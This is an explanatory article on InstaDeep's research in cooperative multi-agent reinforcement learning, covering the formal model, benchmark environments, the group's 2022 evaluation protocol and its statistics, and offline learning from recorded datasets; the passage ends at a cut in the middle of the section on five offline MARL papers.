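# InstaDeep's research on cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning and how to evaluate it

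## Cooperative multi-agent learning and InstaDeep's work on it

Cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) is a branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error to earn one shared reward. An agent is anything that observes and acts, such as a warehouse robot or a soldier in a video game. Researchers hope to use MARL for problems that involve many decision-makers at once, such as self-driving cars and the control of electricity grids (Mahjoub, Abramowitz and colleagues, 2024, *Sable*). Since 2022 a research group at the AI company InstaDeep has built algorithms for MARL and studied how researchers test such algorithms and how far the published results can be trusted.

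In one example of cooperative multi-agent learning, ten robots fetch shelves in a warehouse. When a request comes in for an item, a robot has to drive to the right shelf, carry it to a workstation and bring it back. Each robot's observation is partial because it sees only the few squares around it. The whole team earns a shared reward of one point for each delivery of a requested shelf, whichever robot carried it. If the team makes twelve deliveries in an episode of 500 steps, its return is 12. The joint policy is the rule that turns what the robots have observed into an action for each of them, and training searches for a joint policy with a high return.

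The environment is the simulator, and a task is one fixed configuration of it. Hidaoui, Ebead and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, where a warehouse task is a particular layout of shelves with a particular number of robots.

### The formal model

Researchers write such a task down as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. In the version that Hidaoui and colleagues use, it is a tuple

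$$\langle \mathcal{N}, \mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, P, R, \{\Omega^i\}, \{E_i\}, \gamma \rangle .$$

Here $\mathcal{N}$ is the set of agents, $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of world states, and $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of joint actions, each of which holds one action for every agent. $P$ gives the probability of the next state, and $R$ gives the reward. Agent $i$ can receive the observations in $\Omega^i$, and $E_i$ gives the probability of each. The discount factor $\gamma$ is usually a little below 1.

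One step runs as follows. The warehouse is in state $s_t$, which includes the position of every robot and shelf and all open requests. Robot $i$ does not see $s_t$. All it has to go on is its own history, written $\tau_t^i$: everything it has observed and done since the episode began, in order, ending with what it observes now. The history matters because a robot that passed a blocked aisle ten steps ago can no longer see the blockage. All robots act at once, the team receives $r_t = R(s_t, a_t)$, the warehouse moves to a new state, and each robot gets a new observation. The aim is a joint policy $\pi$ that maximises the expected discounted sum of shared rewards up to a horizon $H$:

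$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H} \gamma^t r_t\right].$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a delivery 100 steps from now counts about 0.37 times as much as a delivery now. Algorithms train on the discounted sum of rewards, but most scores in papers are undiscounted returns.

Mahjoub and colleagues state the model more loosely, leaving out the hidden state and making the reward and the next step depend on the agents' combined observations. Taken literally, this is an easier problem, because a controller that saw all the observations at once would need no memory. The omission seems to be a shortcut in notation, since their algorithm does keep a memory of the past.

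### Why teams are hard to train

If each robot has five actions (turn left, turn right, drive forward, lift or lower a shelf, and wait), two robots have 25 joint actions. Ten robots have $5^{10}$, or 9,765,625, and twenty have about 95 trillion. A network that scored every joint action separately would need an output for each.

The usual way out is to break the joint policy into pieces. The simplest method gives each robot its own probabilities over five actions and multiplies them, so that ten robots need 50 outputs. The price is that the robots can no longer tie their random choices together. Picture two of them at either end of an aisle too narrow to pass in. Both good plans have one robot going and the other waiting. If each flips its own coin, then half the time they both go or both wait, unless training has already settled on a convention. A sequence model avoids this by choosing the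 actions in order, each conditioned on those before it:

$$\pi(a \mid \tau) = \prod_{k=1}^{n} \pi^{i_k}\left(a^{i_k} \mid \tau, a^{i_1}, \dots, a^{i_{k-1}}\right).$$

The second robot's action now depends on the first's, so it waits when the first goes. The network still needs only 50 outputs, but it must produce them one robot at a time.

The field's standard argument for treating a team as several agents rather than one is that the number of joint actions grows rapidly as agents are added. The essay *Common Inaccuracies in Multi-Agent RL Research* points out that this holds where every new agent brings its own body and actions, as robots do. But a modeller can also split one large decision among several agents to make each agent's share smaller.

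A further trouble is that every robot learns while its partners are changing. A robot may discover that the left aisle is quick because its neighbour always takes the right one; then the neighbour changes its habits, and the lesson is out of date. Researchers call this non-stationarity. A small game shows what it can do. Two players each pick one of three actions, and both receive the same payoff:

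| | Second player: 1 | Second player: 2 | Second player: 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First player: 1 | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| First player: 2 | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| First player: 3 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The best outcome is 11. But early in training the partner acts more or less at random, so the first player's three actions earn −6.3, −5.7 and 1.7 on average. Action 3 looks best to both players, so they both choose it and get 5. The first player can then raise the reward to 6 by moving to action 2, and the second can raise it to 7 by following. They get stuck there because any change by one player alone lowers the team's reward, and they can reach 11 only if both switch at the same time. A single controller choosing both players' actions avoids this problem because it has only nine combinations to try.

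This is the Climbing game. In *Is an Exponentially Growing Action Space Really That Bad?*, de Kock, Pretorius and Shock (2025) used it to test how much the number of joint actions matters in practice. They compared one central controller with independent learners, using InstaDeep's code base, Mava. The central controller escaped the trap. Given enough training, it also outperformed the independent learners in larger games of the same kind, with up to seven agents and eight actions each (about 2.1 million joint actions). It did less well on more realistic simulators, where it kept up on small food-gathering tasks but learned slowly on warehouse tasks and used far more memory on simulated battles.

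De Kock and colleagues conclude that full central control works only at small scale. That seems right for memory in the battles. The warehouse result is harder to attribute to the number of joint actions, since those warehouses held two or four robots, and four robots with five actions each have only 625 combinations. The rarity of rewards in that simulator may have mattered more.

### Three ways of organising the learning

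Algorithms differ in who knows what during training, and in what the robots need once they are at work.

In independent learning, each agent treats its partners as part of the environment and learns from its own observations. Independent PPO (IPPO) is the usual example. It applies proximal policy optimisation, a standard single-agent method that shifts a policy towards actions that turned out better than expected and limits the size of each shift. Once deployed, a robot trained this way needs only its own sensors. Despite the name, the agents often share one set of network weights, with an identifier to distinguish them.

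Centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE) lets agents share information while they learn but not afterwards. QMIX does this with a value function, which estimates the return that will follow from a joint action. It combines one value per robot into a value for the team, so that when each robot picks its own highest-valued action, together they pick the highest-valued joint action. MAPPO, the multi-agent version of PPO, trains the robots' policies using a critic, a second network that receives information about the whole situation and estimates how well the team is doing. The critic is not needed after training. Both methods require a simulator or control room with access to everything during training, but each trained robot then acts on its own observations.

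Fully centralised methods still pool the agents' observations at deployment. The Multi-Agent Transformer, a sequence model, reads every agent's observation at each step and then outputs the agents' actions one after another. Robots controlled this way need a reliable link that can carry all observations to one place and all commands back within a single step. According to Mahjoub and colleagues, this class of methods performs best at moderate scale and uses the most memory.

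InstaDeep's algorithms Sable and Oryx are centralised, so when one of them beats MAPPO or QMIX, part of the margin may come from information that the losing algorithm lacks at deployment. The Multi-Agent Transformer is a fairer comparison because it is also centralised. The distinction hardly matters in a warehouse with good wireless coverage, but robots that lose contact with each other cannot use centralised algorithms.

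### The test environments

Nobody in this literature trains on real warehouses. The same few simulators come up again and again:

- SMAC, the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, sets a team of units from the game StarCraft II, one agent to a unit, against the game's built-in opponent on 23 maps.
- SMAX recreates such battles in JAX, a programming library for graphics chips and similar hardware, and runs many times faster because it does without the game itself.
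- RWARE is the robotic warehouse, with a reward only when a requested shelf arrives.
- Multi-agent MuJoCo divides the joints of one simulated body, such as a four-legged walker, among several agents that must make it move; MABrax is a faster counterpart.
- MPE, the multi-agent particle environment, has dots moving on a plane with simple goals, such as covering a set of landmarks without colliding.
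- Level-based foraging (LBF) puts agents and food on a grid and gives each a level; agents can pick up a piece of food only if their levels together match it.
- Connector asks each agent to lay a path across a grid to its own target without crossing anyone else's.

Connector comes from Jumanji, a suite of environments that InstaDeep published. In *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL*, Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues (2022) examined which environments papers used and found that SMAC had become a key benchmark, rivalled only by MPE.

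Tasks within one environment can differ a lot. Hidaoui and colleagues describe tasks by the number of robots and shelves in RWARE, the numbers of allies and enemies in SMAX, the size and crowding of the grid in Connector, and the number of agents and their highest level in LBF. Good results with two robots in a small warehouse are therefore little evidence that an algorithm will do well with eight in a large one.

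*Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (2025) argues that modern environments may not properly test the core assumptions of the Dec-POMDP. Agents can succeed by learning brittle habits that fit their training partners, without basing their behaviour on what they observe. In the warehouse, for example, a robot might turn left at step 40 because its partner has always turned right at that step. The same models learned to act on their observations when the task required it, so the paper attributes the problem to the benchmarks. If that is right, a high return in some of these environments is weaker evidence of coordination than it seems.

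### Why one algorithm gives different results

Two training runs of the same algorithm on the same task will get different scores, sometimes wildly different. Each run uses random numbers, which the computer generates from a starting value called the seed, to set the network's first weights, to vary the actions that the robots try out, and often to determine events in the simulator. Small differences then grow because the agents learn from data that their own behaviour produces. A team that doesn't happen to make a delivery early may drive around for millions of steps and learn nothing, because it has no success to learn from. Cooperation adds another source of variation, since one run may settle on a good convention and another on a poor one, like the players stuck at 7 when they could have had 11.

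Suppose an algorithm solves a task in half of its training runs, scoring 10, and fails in the other half, scoring 0. Its true average is 5. If many laboratories each test it with three seeds, about one in eight will honestly report an average of 10, and another one in eight will honestly report 0. Testing one trained team for more episodes does not help, because it measures that team more precisely but doesn't show what the next training run would produce.

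Only more training runs reduce that uncertainty, and they are expensive. Gorsane and colleagues found that published papers followed no clear standard for the number of runs, and most used few. They attributed the low numbers to the cost of computing but still considered them a concern when a paper makes statistical claims.

### The group and its papers

InstaDeep began in 2014 as a Tunisian start-up. The German vaccine maker BioNTech completed its purchase of the company on 31 July 2023 and made it a London-based subsidiary (BioNTech, 2023). Researchers from the University of Cape Town, Stellenbosch University, the African research institute AIMS and Tunisia's National School of Computer Science also appear as authors on the papers, some as InstaDeep interns. The first paper in the series, a survey and evaluation protocol by Gorsane and colleagues, appeared in 2022. Datasets for offline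 MARL, in which agents learn from recorded data without new interaction, followed in 2023. InstaDeep's *Research* page lists the re-test of published offline algorithms under the NeurIPS conference in 2024, and Sable, first made public in 2024, under ICML in 2025. Oryx, which adapts Sable's design to offline learning, appeared at NeurIPS in December 2025. The paper by Hidaoui and colleagues, published in September 2026, trains such models on several tasks at once and tests them on tasks not used in training.

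## A survey of 75 papers and the evaluation protocol of 2022

The first paper in InstaDeep's series examines how researchers had been testing cooperative algorithms and proposes a common protocol. Gorsane and colleagues searched for work on multi-agent learning up to 8 April 2022 and followed up reference lists. They kept 75 peer-reviewed papers, published from 2016 onwards, that dealt only with cooperation. From each, they recorded by hand the algorithms, simulators, tasks, number of training runs, scores, and how the paper summarised those scores. Where a paper showed only a curve, they read the final score off the plot, aiming to be accurate to within 5%.

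Gorsane and colleagues set out to include the best-known algorithms rather than draw a random sample of papers, so their percentages describe prominent work better than they describe the field as a whole.

### Conflicting scores and missing details

The 75 papers cover 150 algorithms, nearly three quarters of which appear in only one paper. QMIX appears in 35, so its scores on the same map can be compared across papers, and they should be roughly the same whoever runs the algorithm.

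Twelve papers gave a win rate for QMIX on the SMAC map MMM2, and the rates differed widely. Some of the spread came from differences in StarCraft II version and training length, which ranged from 2 million to 60 million steps. But papers that matched on both, and on every other detail they disclosed, still reported different rates. Gorsane and colleagues blame unreported differences in code or evaluation. Chance probably played a part too, since five training runs were typical on SMAC, and published averages alone are not enough to tell the two causes apart. Either way, a new algorithm can look good simply because it was compared with a weak QMIX.

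Many papers also left out information readers need to judge the scores. Of the 75, 26 gave no measure of uncertainty and 22 did not give the number of training runs. Only 20 stated how often training was paused to evaluate the team. Roughly 40% of the papers from 2021 had no ablation study, a smaller share than in earlier years. In an ablation study, researchers remove one component of a new algorithm and train it again to see whether that component produces the gain.

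Gorsane and colleagues also looked up the highest win rate reported each year on 14 popular SMAC maps. By 2021 it was at or near 100% on most maps and 80–90% on a few. They ask whether the field had overfitted to SMAC, meaning that researchers had tuned their algorithms to these particular battles. High win rates aren't enough to show this, because a very good algorithm would also win every battle. A better test is to try the winning algorithms on other tasks. Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2025) did this in *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, using tasks with no opposing team, such as cooking and warehouse work. Many algorithms that had led on SMAC and a football simulator could do worse there than standard ones, which supports the concern about overfitting.

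### Fourteen maps or six

Researchers had not agreed on which of SMAC's 23 maps to test on. To see how much the choice could matter, Gorsane and colleagues used the raw results that SMAC's creators had published in 2019. These results cover five training runs on each of 14 maps for four algorithms: QMIX; its forerunner VDN, which adds up the agents' values; IQL, in which each agent learns independently; and COMA, which trains the agents with a central critic.

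On all 14 maps, the re-analysis agreed with the original paper that QMIX won more battles than the other three algorithms and learned faster. Gorsane and colleagues then repeated the comparison, without any new training, on only six maps, two from each level of difficulty, a common kind of selection in the literature. On those six, QMIX and VDN tied, and VDN learned faster.

The result shows that a selection of ordinary size and balance can erase a published advantage, but not that any author chose maps for that purpose. There are 3,003 ways to pick six maps from 14, and Gorsane and colleagues do not report how many would have the same effect. The smaller set also has only 30 runs per algorithm, against 70 in the full data, and with less data some real differences will look like ties. A laboratory that drops the slowest maps just to save computing time also changes the comparison, and can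 mislead readers without intending to.

Gorsane and colleagues want each environment's designers to specify a compulsory set of tasks. *MARL-BattleGrounds* (2026), a benchmark for competing teams, cites the re-analysis as one of its reasons for testing every method on the same maps.

### The protocol, step by step

Gorsane and colleagues present their protocol mostly as a collection of existing ideas. They take the statistics from *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021), which dealt with single agents, mainly in Atari games. They take the way of scoring a training run from *GEP-PG* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018).

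Each algorithm gets ten training runs on each task, a number Gorsane and colleagues took from Agarwal and colleagues. Off-policy algorithms such as QMIX, which store and reuse old experience, train for 2 million steps, while on-policy algorithms such as MAPPO, which learn only from fresh experience, train for 20 million. The preprint gives both figures, but the version in the NeurIPS proceedings gives only the 2 million. Training pauses every 10,000 steps while the team plays 32 evaluation episodes, so an off-policy run includes 200 evaluations and 6,400 evaluation episodes.

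These defaults follow the field's most common settings, but only a minority of the 75 papers used each one. Twenty trained for 2 million steps, four used 32 evaluation episodes, and four evaluated every 10,000 steps.

The protocol then scores each run by its absolute return, which is found by taking the best joint policy from any point in training and testing it again over 320 new episodes. The usual practice was to average over the last few evaluations. Colas and colleagues objected that training can be unstable, so the last policies may not be the best ones, and that an average over several different policies doesn't show how well any one of them performs.

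The new test matters because the highest score among many noisy evaluations is partly due to luck. If a team's true win rate stays at 50% throughout training, it will win around 16 of 32 episodes in most evaluations, but about 24, or 75%, in the best of 200. In a fresh test over 320 episodes, it will win about 50% again.

The absolute return favours algorithms that peak and then collapse, since only the peak counts. That is reasonable if the user saves the best version, as practitioners typically do. Counting only the peak also makes the scores hard to compare with those in other papers. Agarwal and colleagues found that on one Atari benchmark, switching between maximum scores and end-of-training scores changed the results by more than the real difference between the algorithms.

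The protocol then rescales each task's returns to between 0 and 1 and puts them in a table, with a row for each training run and a column for each task. The main summary of the table is the interquartile mean (IQM). For example, the eight scores 0, 0.1, 0.5, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 1.0 have a median of 0.85 and a mean of 0.64, which is pulled down by two failures. The IQM leaves out the two lowest and two highest scores and averages the other four, which gives 0.775.

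If the 0.5 fell to 0.2, the median would stay at 0.85 while the IQM would drop to 0.70. So the IQM uses more of the data than the median, and it needs fewer runs to give a narrow interval. But the IQM would not change if the 0.1 rose to 0.5, because it ignores the worst quarter of the scores. The performance profile, another of the protocol's outputs, is better for spotting failed training runs because it plots the share of runs that score above each level.

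A stratified bootstrap estimates the uncertainty. For each task, it draws ten runs at random with replacement from the ten available, so some runs may appear twice and others not at all. It then computes the IQM of the redrawn table. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Because the tasks stay fixed, the interval does not measure how the algorithms would have done on other maps, and it would not have revealed the problem with the six-map selection.

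The protocol also asks for the probability of improvement of one algorithm over another. This is the chance that a run of the first algorithm outscores a run of the second on a given task, averaged over all the tasks. A value of 0.5 means no difference. The measure ignores the size of the gain. When Agarwal and colleagues applied it to published claims on the Procgen video games, a number of the claimed improvements were only 50–70% likely.

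The remaining rules concern fairness and openness. Researchers should compare against the strongest published competitor, tune every algorithm with the same computing budget, and use more than one environment. They should also publish all settings, ablations, code and raw results. Raw results are especially useful, since the SMAC re-analysis depended on them.

### A problem with the normalisation

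The rescaling is the weakest part of the protocol. For a return $G$ on a given task, the normalised score is

$$\frac{G - G_{\min}}{G_{\max} - G_{\min}},$$

where the minimum and maximum come from the algorithms in the comparison. If the rivals score 10 and 14, a return of 12 becomes 0.5. Add a rival that scores 20, and the same return becomes 0.2. Normalised scores from two papers with different baselines therefore cannot be compared. Agarwal and colleagues describe a safer method for Atari, with fixed reference points: a random player gets 0 and an average human gets 1.

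The choice of rivals can even reverse a ranking within one paper. In this invented example, all ten runs of an algorithm get the same return on a given task:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | IQM without C | IQM with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm A | 14 | 14 | 10 | 0.81 | 0.08 |
| Algorithm B | 10 | 10 | 14 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

Algorithm C scores 50 on the first two tasks and 12 on the third. Adding it to the comparison nearly eliminates A's advantage on tasks 1 and 2 but leaves B's advantage on task 3 intact. B now ranks above A, although neither algorithm has changed.

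These numbers are extreme, but milder ones can produce the same effect. The probability of improvement is unaffected because it depends only on which run scores higher within a task, so A beats B with probability 0.67 whether or not C takes part. Win rates also avoid the problem, since they already lie between 0 and 1 and need no rescaling. The optimality gap, another measure in the protocol, is affected. Agarwal and colleagues meant it to show how far an algorithm falls short of a fixed target such as human performance, but here the target is whatever the best competitor reached, and the gap is 1 minus the mean score.

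### The cost of ten runs and the limit to shared rewards

Ten runs of four algorithms on 14 maps make 560 separate trainings, twice as many as with five runs. In *CRAX* (2026), a single-agent benchmark, the 95% interval extended on average about 90% of the mean to either side with two runs, 40% with three and 22% with five. Further runs narrowed it little on most tasks. By the usual square-root rule, going from five runs to ten would narrow 22% to about 16%, which is necessary if the algorithms are close but hardly justifies the extra training if they differ hugely. *CRAX* also warns that results on a task can look settled after a few runs when they aren't, and that the interval doesn't reveal this.

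Ten runs are not always enough, either. Agarwal and colleagues found that ten gave reliable intervals when they pooled results over 26 Atari games, or 260 scores per algorithm. Gorsane and colleagues demonstrated their protocol on a single task, scheduling five trains in the Flatland simulator. QMIX had an IQM of 0.59 with an interval from 0.19 to 0.95, and VDN had 0.58 with an interval from 0.13 to 0.95. IQL had an IQM of only 0.31, but its interval still overlapped both. These results don't support a strong conclusion about which algorithm was better, and Gorsane and colleagues didn't draw one.

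The protocol also applies only where all agents share one reward, so that a single return measures the team's performance. When teams compete, a team's score depends on its opponent, so *MARL-BattleGrounds* uses Elo ratings, as in chess. *A Meta-Game Evaluation Framework for Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats whole algorithms as strategies in a larger game and studies how they fare against each other. In cooperative games, the protocol tests agents only with the partners they trained with, so it would not show whether agents from runs with different conventions can work together.

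### Adoption since 2022

InstaDeep's group soon repeated the survey in *How much can change in a year?* (Singh, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2023), adding 29 papers from April to December 2022. Published scores for QMIX still varied widely except on easy maps, and the share of papers that stated their number of evaluation runs fell from 75% in 2021 to 63%. Researchers did use fewer of the easy SMAC maps, which was welcome because SMAC's creators had found that a team could solve the original battles just by memorising what to do at each time step.

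In the follow-up, Singh and colleagues write that the tendency to show a measure of spread went from 33.8% to 31%. But 33.8% is the first survey's figure for papers with no such measure, so both numbers are presumably the share of papers that left it out, which was still about a third. The follow-up is weak evidence of the protocol's influence, because the protocol appeared only in September 2022, too late for most of the papers it covers to use it.

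The software is more widely used. InstaDeep's *MARL-eval* (2022) is a free package that turns raw results into the protocol's tables and plots, using the statistical library of Agarwal and colleagues. It requires the same tasks, the same number of runs and the same number of evaluations for every algorithm. The last requirement is hard to reconcile with the protocol's longer training for on-policy methods. At one evaluation per 10,000 steps, they would have 2,000 evaluations, while off-policy methods would have 200.

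The package had only 76 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub in March 2025, but it reached a wider audience through *BenchMARL* (2023), a training library with contributors from Meta's PyTorch team. According to BenchMARL's *Reporting and plotting*, the library saves results in MARL-eval's format by default. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends BenchMARL for standardised evaluation. The shared file format makes good statistics easier, but researchers can still do fewer than ten runs.

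Recent papers suggest that many researchers don't follow the protocol. *Coordination Matters* (2026) reports means with 95% intervals over five runs. *MAGIC* (2026) also uses five runs and reports standard deviations or shaded bands. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for V2X Resource Allocation* (2026), on radio links between vehicles, uses five runs and nine evaluation episodes, though it sets separate training lengths for on-policy and off-policy methods. *Enhancing Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with State Modelling and Adversarial Exploration* (2025) reports intervals that cover only the middle half of the results, whereas the protocol calls for 95% intervals. Papadopoulos and colleagues, who cite the 2022 survey, add that papers do not often report training times, which makes it hard to weigh a result against the computing it took.

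*Dispelling the Mirage of Progress in Offline MARL* (2024), a later InstaDeep paper with separate guidelines for offline learning, describes ten seeds as a standard "adopted by the online MARL community". The examples with five runs cast some doubt on that description, but only a new count could give percentages for the field.

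## Recorded datasets and the re-test of published offline algorithms

The 2022 protocol assumes that researchers have a simulator in which they can train a team for millions of steps and test it at any time. Many real systems have no simulator good enough for that. A warehouse operator could hardly let ten untrained robots drive at random for weeks, but may well have years of logs from its current controller. Offline MARL learns a joint policy from such logs alone. Each entry records the agents' observations, their actions, the resulting reward and their next observations.

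An offline learner cannot try actions to check its estimates, so it may overvalue actions missing from the dataset without discovering the error. Its agents may also adapt to how their partners acted in the dataset, although those partners now behave differently.

### Extrapolation error, behaviour cloning and CQL

Many algorithms, QMIX among them, learn a value $Q(s,a)$ for each action $a$ in each state $s$. They train it by moving it towards the target

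$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a').$$

The log supplies the reward $r$ and the next state $s'$. But the maximum runs over all actions, including those never taken in $s'$, and the network has to estimate their values without data. Suppose the robots in the log always drove forward in a certain aisle, where driving forward is worth 5, and the network estimates 9 for turning left. The maximum is then 9, and the error spreads to the values of earlier steps. An online learner would turn left, gain nothing and correct the estimate, but an offline learner cannot try the action, so the error remains. Researchers call this extrapolation error.

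The problem is worse for teams because a log covers a smaller share of their joint actions. If each of ten robots has a 90% chance of choosing an action it also took in the log, all ten do so only 35% of the time. In *Counterfactual Conservative Q Learning for Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Shao, Qu and colleagues (2023) trained plain QMIX on 1,000 recorded steps of a toy problem with five agents and three states. Its value estimates grew exponentially, and the resulting policy was poor.

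Behaviour cloning avoids the problem because it doesn't estimate values. It trains a network to give high probability to the logged actions, so the resulting policy usually performs about as well as the behaviour it copies.

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) keeps the values but adds a penalty to the usual prediction error:

$$\alpha\left(\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \mu}[Q(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \mathcal{D}}[Q(s,a)]\right).$$

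Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset, and $\mu$ proposes other actions, for example at random. Training reduces the penalty by lowering the values of proposed actions and raising those of recorded actions. In the aisle, the value of 9 for turning left falls because no record supports it, while the prediction error keeps the value of driving forward near 5. A larger $\alpha$ makes the learner more cautious.

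With a team, the designer must also decide which joint actions to penalise. Shao and colleagues show that treating the team as a single agent makes the pessimism multiply across agents. If each agent $i$ strays from the data by $D_i$, the team strays by $\prod_i (D_i + 1) - 1$. With $D_i = 1$ for every agent, the team's figure is 3 for two agents and 1,023 for ten. Their algorithm, CFCQL, varies one agent's action at a time, leaves the others as recorded and averages the results, which keeps the figure at 1 in both cases.

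### Miscoordination

A team can go wrong even if every agent knows the rewards exactly. Tilbury, Formanek and colleagues (2024), in *Coordination Failure in Cooperative Offline MARL*, show this with a game in which two players each choose a number and both receive the product:

$$R(a_x, a_y) = a_x a_y.$$

The players do well if they choose large numbers with the same sign. They learn by a common method that Tilbury and colleagues call "best response under data". Each player takes a recorded pair of actions, holds the partner's number fixed and adjusts its own policy to do better with it.

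Suppose the recorded pair is 2 and −1, and both players currently choose 0. The first player's recorded partner chose −1, and negative numbers earn a positive reward against −1, so the first player moves down. The second player's recorded partner chose 2, so the second player moves up. If each step is a tenth of the slope, ten updates take them to −1 and 2. The reward falls from 0 to −2 because each player adjusted to its partner's recorded choice instead of its partner's current one.

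Over a whole dataset, only the averages matter in this game. Each player moves up if the other's average recorded number is positive and down if it is negative, wherever the two now stand. Tilbury and colleagues drew data evenly from −1 to 1, and the averages happened to be −0.02 and 0.04, which was enough to send the players towards low rewards from all three starting points. Players who could keep collecting data recovered, because the new data reflected what their partners were now doing.

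More varied data can make matters worse. Another of the games has the reward

$$R = -(a_x^2 + a_y^2) - 4(a_x a_y)^2 + 5a_x a_y,$$

which is highest, at 0.56, when both players choose about 0.61 or both choose −0.61. If every record sits exactly at 0.61, the players learn to play 0.61. With a standard deviation of 1 around the same centre, the formula that Tilbury and colleagues derive puts them at 0.24, where the reward is only 0.15. Data centred on zero lead to zero, however much of it there is. *CODA* (2026), which reuses these games, also reports the failure on a dataset that covers the whole range of actions, so missing data cannot be the full explanation.

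The remedy of Tilbury and colleagues is to draw a record more often when its joint action resembles what the team would do now. A record at distance $d$ from the current joint policy gets the priority

$$\max\left(e^{-\alpha d^2}, \epsilon\right),$$

where $\alpha$ sets how fast the priority falls with distance and the small number $\epsilon$ keeps distant records from disappearing altogether. In the game with two peaks, this led the players to the peak on every dataset tested. Tilbury and colleagues report that it also helped on two datasets for HalfCheetah, a simulated runner whose joints two agents control. Two agents and one body are thin evidence for larger teams, and the authors concede that a good measure of distance is hard to find when actions have many dimensions. *CODA* pursues the same idea with a generative model that produces synthetic records resembling the current joint policy.

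### Off-the-Grid MARL

Early papers on offline MARL mostly recorded their own data, some of them in a single simulator. In *Off-the-Grid MARL*, Formanek, Jeewa and colleagues (2023) released a shared collection of datasets. It covers SMAC and its less predictable successor SMACv2, multi-agent MuJoCo, train scheduling in Flatland, two energy-management simulators and several games that agents see as pixels. Teams range from 2 to 27 agents.

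Formanek and colleagues partly trained online algorithms such as QMIX and recorded their play. Most datasets hold about a million steps. Each combines play from three separately trained joint policies, with a little random noise added to their actions, to vary the behaviour. The labels Good, Medium and Poor reflect the quality of the recorded play, with boundaries set separately for each simulator. On the SMAC map 5m_vs_6m, for instance, the Good, Medium and Poor datasets have average returns of 16.6, 12.8 and 7.7. Replay datasets mix all three levels.

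The collection came with results for standard algorithms, each from ten training runs. The table gives some of these results for Co-op Pong, in which two paddles keep a ball in play, and Pursuit, in which eight agents chase targets. MAICQ stays close to the data by weighting recorded actions by their estimated value.

| Dataset | Average return in the data | Behaviour cloning | QMIX | QMIX + CQL | MAICQ |
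|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-op Pong, Good | 65.1 | 31.2 | 0.6 | 90.0 | 75.4 |
| Co-op Pong, Poor | 14.4 | 1.0 | 14.4 | 52.7 | 74.8 |
| Pursuit, Good | 79.5 | 78.3 | 6.7 | 54.4 | 92.7 |
| Pursuit, Poor | −27.3 | −18.5 | −43.7 | −19.6 | −4.1 |

Plain QMIX learned almost nothing from good Pong data, and adding CQL raised its return from 0.6 to 90, as expected if extrapolation error was the problem. Offline learning can also far outperform the recorded behaviour. MAICQ reached 74.8 from recordings that averaged 14.4. Behaviour cloning matched the average return of its data on Pursuit but reached only half of it on good Pong data, perhaps because a single copying mistake can lose the ball.

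Other researchers have adopted the datasets, and the review *Toward Adaptable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents them as its example of an offline benchmark. But nearly all the recorded players are learning algorithms, while logs from a real warehouse would come from human operators or hand-written controllers. Only one dataset in the collection records people playing a game.

### Datasets with the same average return

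A label such as "Medium" gives little information about what a dataset contains. In *Putting Data at the Centre of Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Formanek, Beyers and colleagues (2024) surveyed 13 papers and counted ten that had generated at least some of their own data. The true number is at least eleven, because the survey lists the paper behind the algorithm OMIGA as reusing other people's recordings, but that paper also recorded its own MuJoCo data. Only three papers reported the standard deviation of the returns in their datasets, and several did not report the mean.

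Formanek and colleagues then built datasets that differed in one respect at a time. On three SMAC maps, teams performed better when trained on data with a higher average return. When the average return was fixed at 10, teams did best with a moderate spread of returns in the data. Two HalfCheetah datasets had nearly the same mean return (3,688 and 3,665) and standard deviation, but MADDPG with CQL, a method for continuous actions, learned clearly different policies from them.

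One comparison used two "Medium" datasets for 5m_vs_6m, one from *Off-the-Grid MARL* and one from the CFCQL paper. Formanek and colleagues selected episodes so that both had a mean return of 12.05, a standard deviation of 4.36 and almost identical histograms. Over ten runs on each dataset, the same algorithm still reached significantly different returns. In the CFCQL data, 90% of the combinations of state and joint action repeated earlier ones, compared with 17% in the *Off-the-Grid MARL* data. Repetition may explain the gap, but the datasets come from different sources and could differ in other ways. Formanek and colleagues present these examples only as proof that such effects can occur.

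The 2026 journal version examines 43 SMAC datasets for general patterns. A dataset's average return predicted published scores most reliably. In the pooled data, MAICQ and "MACQL" tended to score slightly lower on datasets with more varied joint actions. That pooled result deserves little weight because the scores come from three different papers and the name MACQL does not always refer to the same algorithm.

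Under the paper's guidelines, researchers should use existing datasets where they can. Anyone who makes a new one should state the simulator version and how they recorded the data, report the spread of returns and the share of repeated joint actions, and provide a download link that will last. The group also converted 88 datasets, including those of several other laboratories, to one format and put them online.

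### Five leading papers

*Dispelling the Mirage of Progress in Offline MARL* examines the papers that introduced the algorithms MAICQ, OMAR, MADT, CFCQL and OMIGA, all published at leading venues. Together they used 12 SMAC maps. No map appeared in all five papers, and six maps appeared in only one. Four of the papers used five training runs, and the fifth did not report how many it used.

All five papers claimed to beat a multi-agent version of CQL, but they used different versions. Some added CQL to a method that combines the agents' values, as QMIX does, and one added it to MADDPG, which trains each agent's policy with a critic that takes all agents' actions as input. Only the CFCQL paper came with full code for its CQL baseline. To test whether the choice matters, the InstaDeep group trained QMIX with CQL and MADDPG with CQL on three SMAC maps. MADDPG did better on 8m and QMIX did better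 on 5m_vs_6m, so an author could choose the weaker baseline for a given map and still accurately call it multi-agent CQL.

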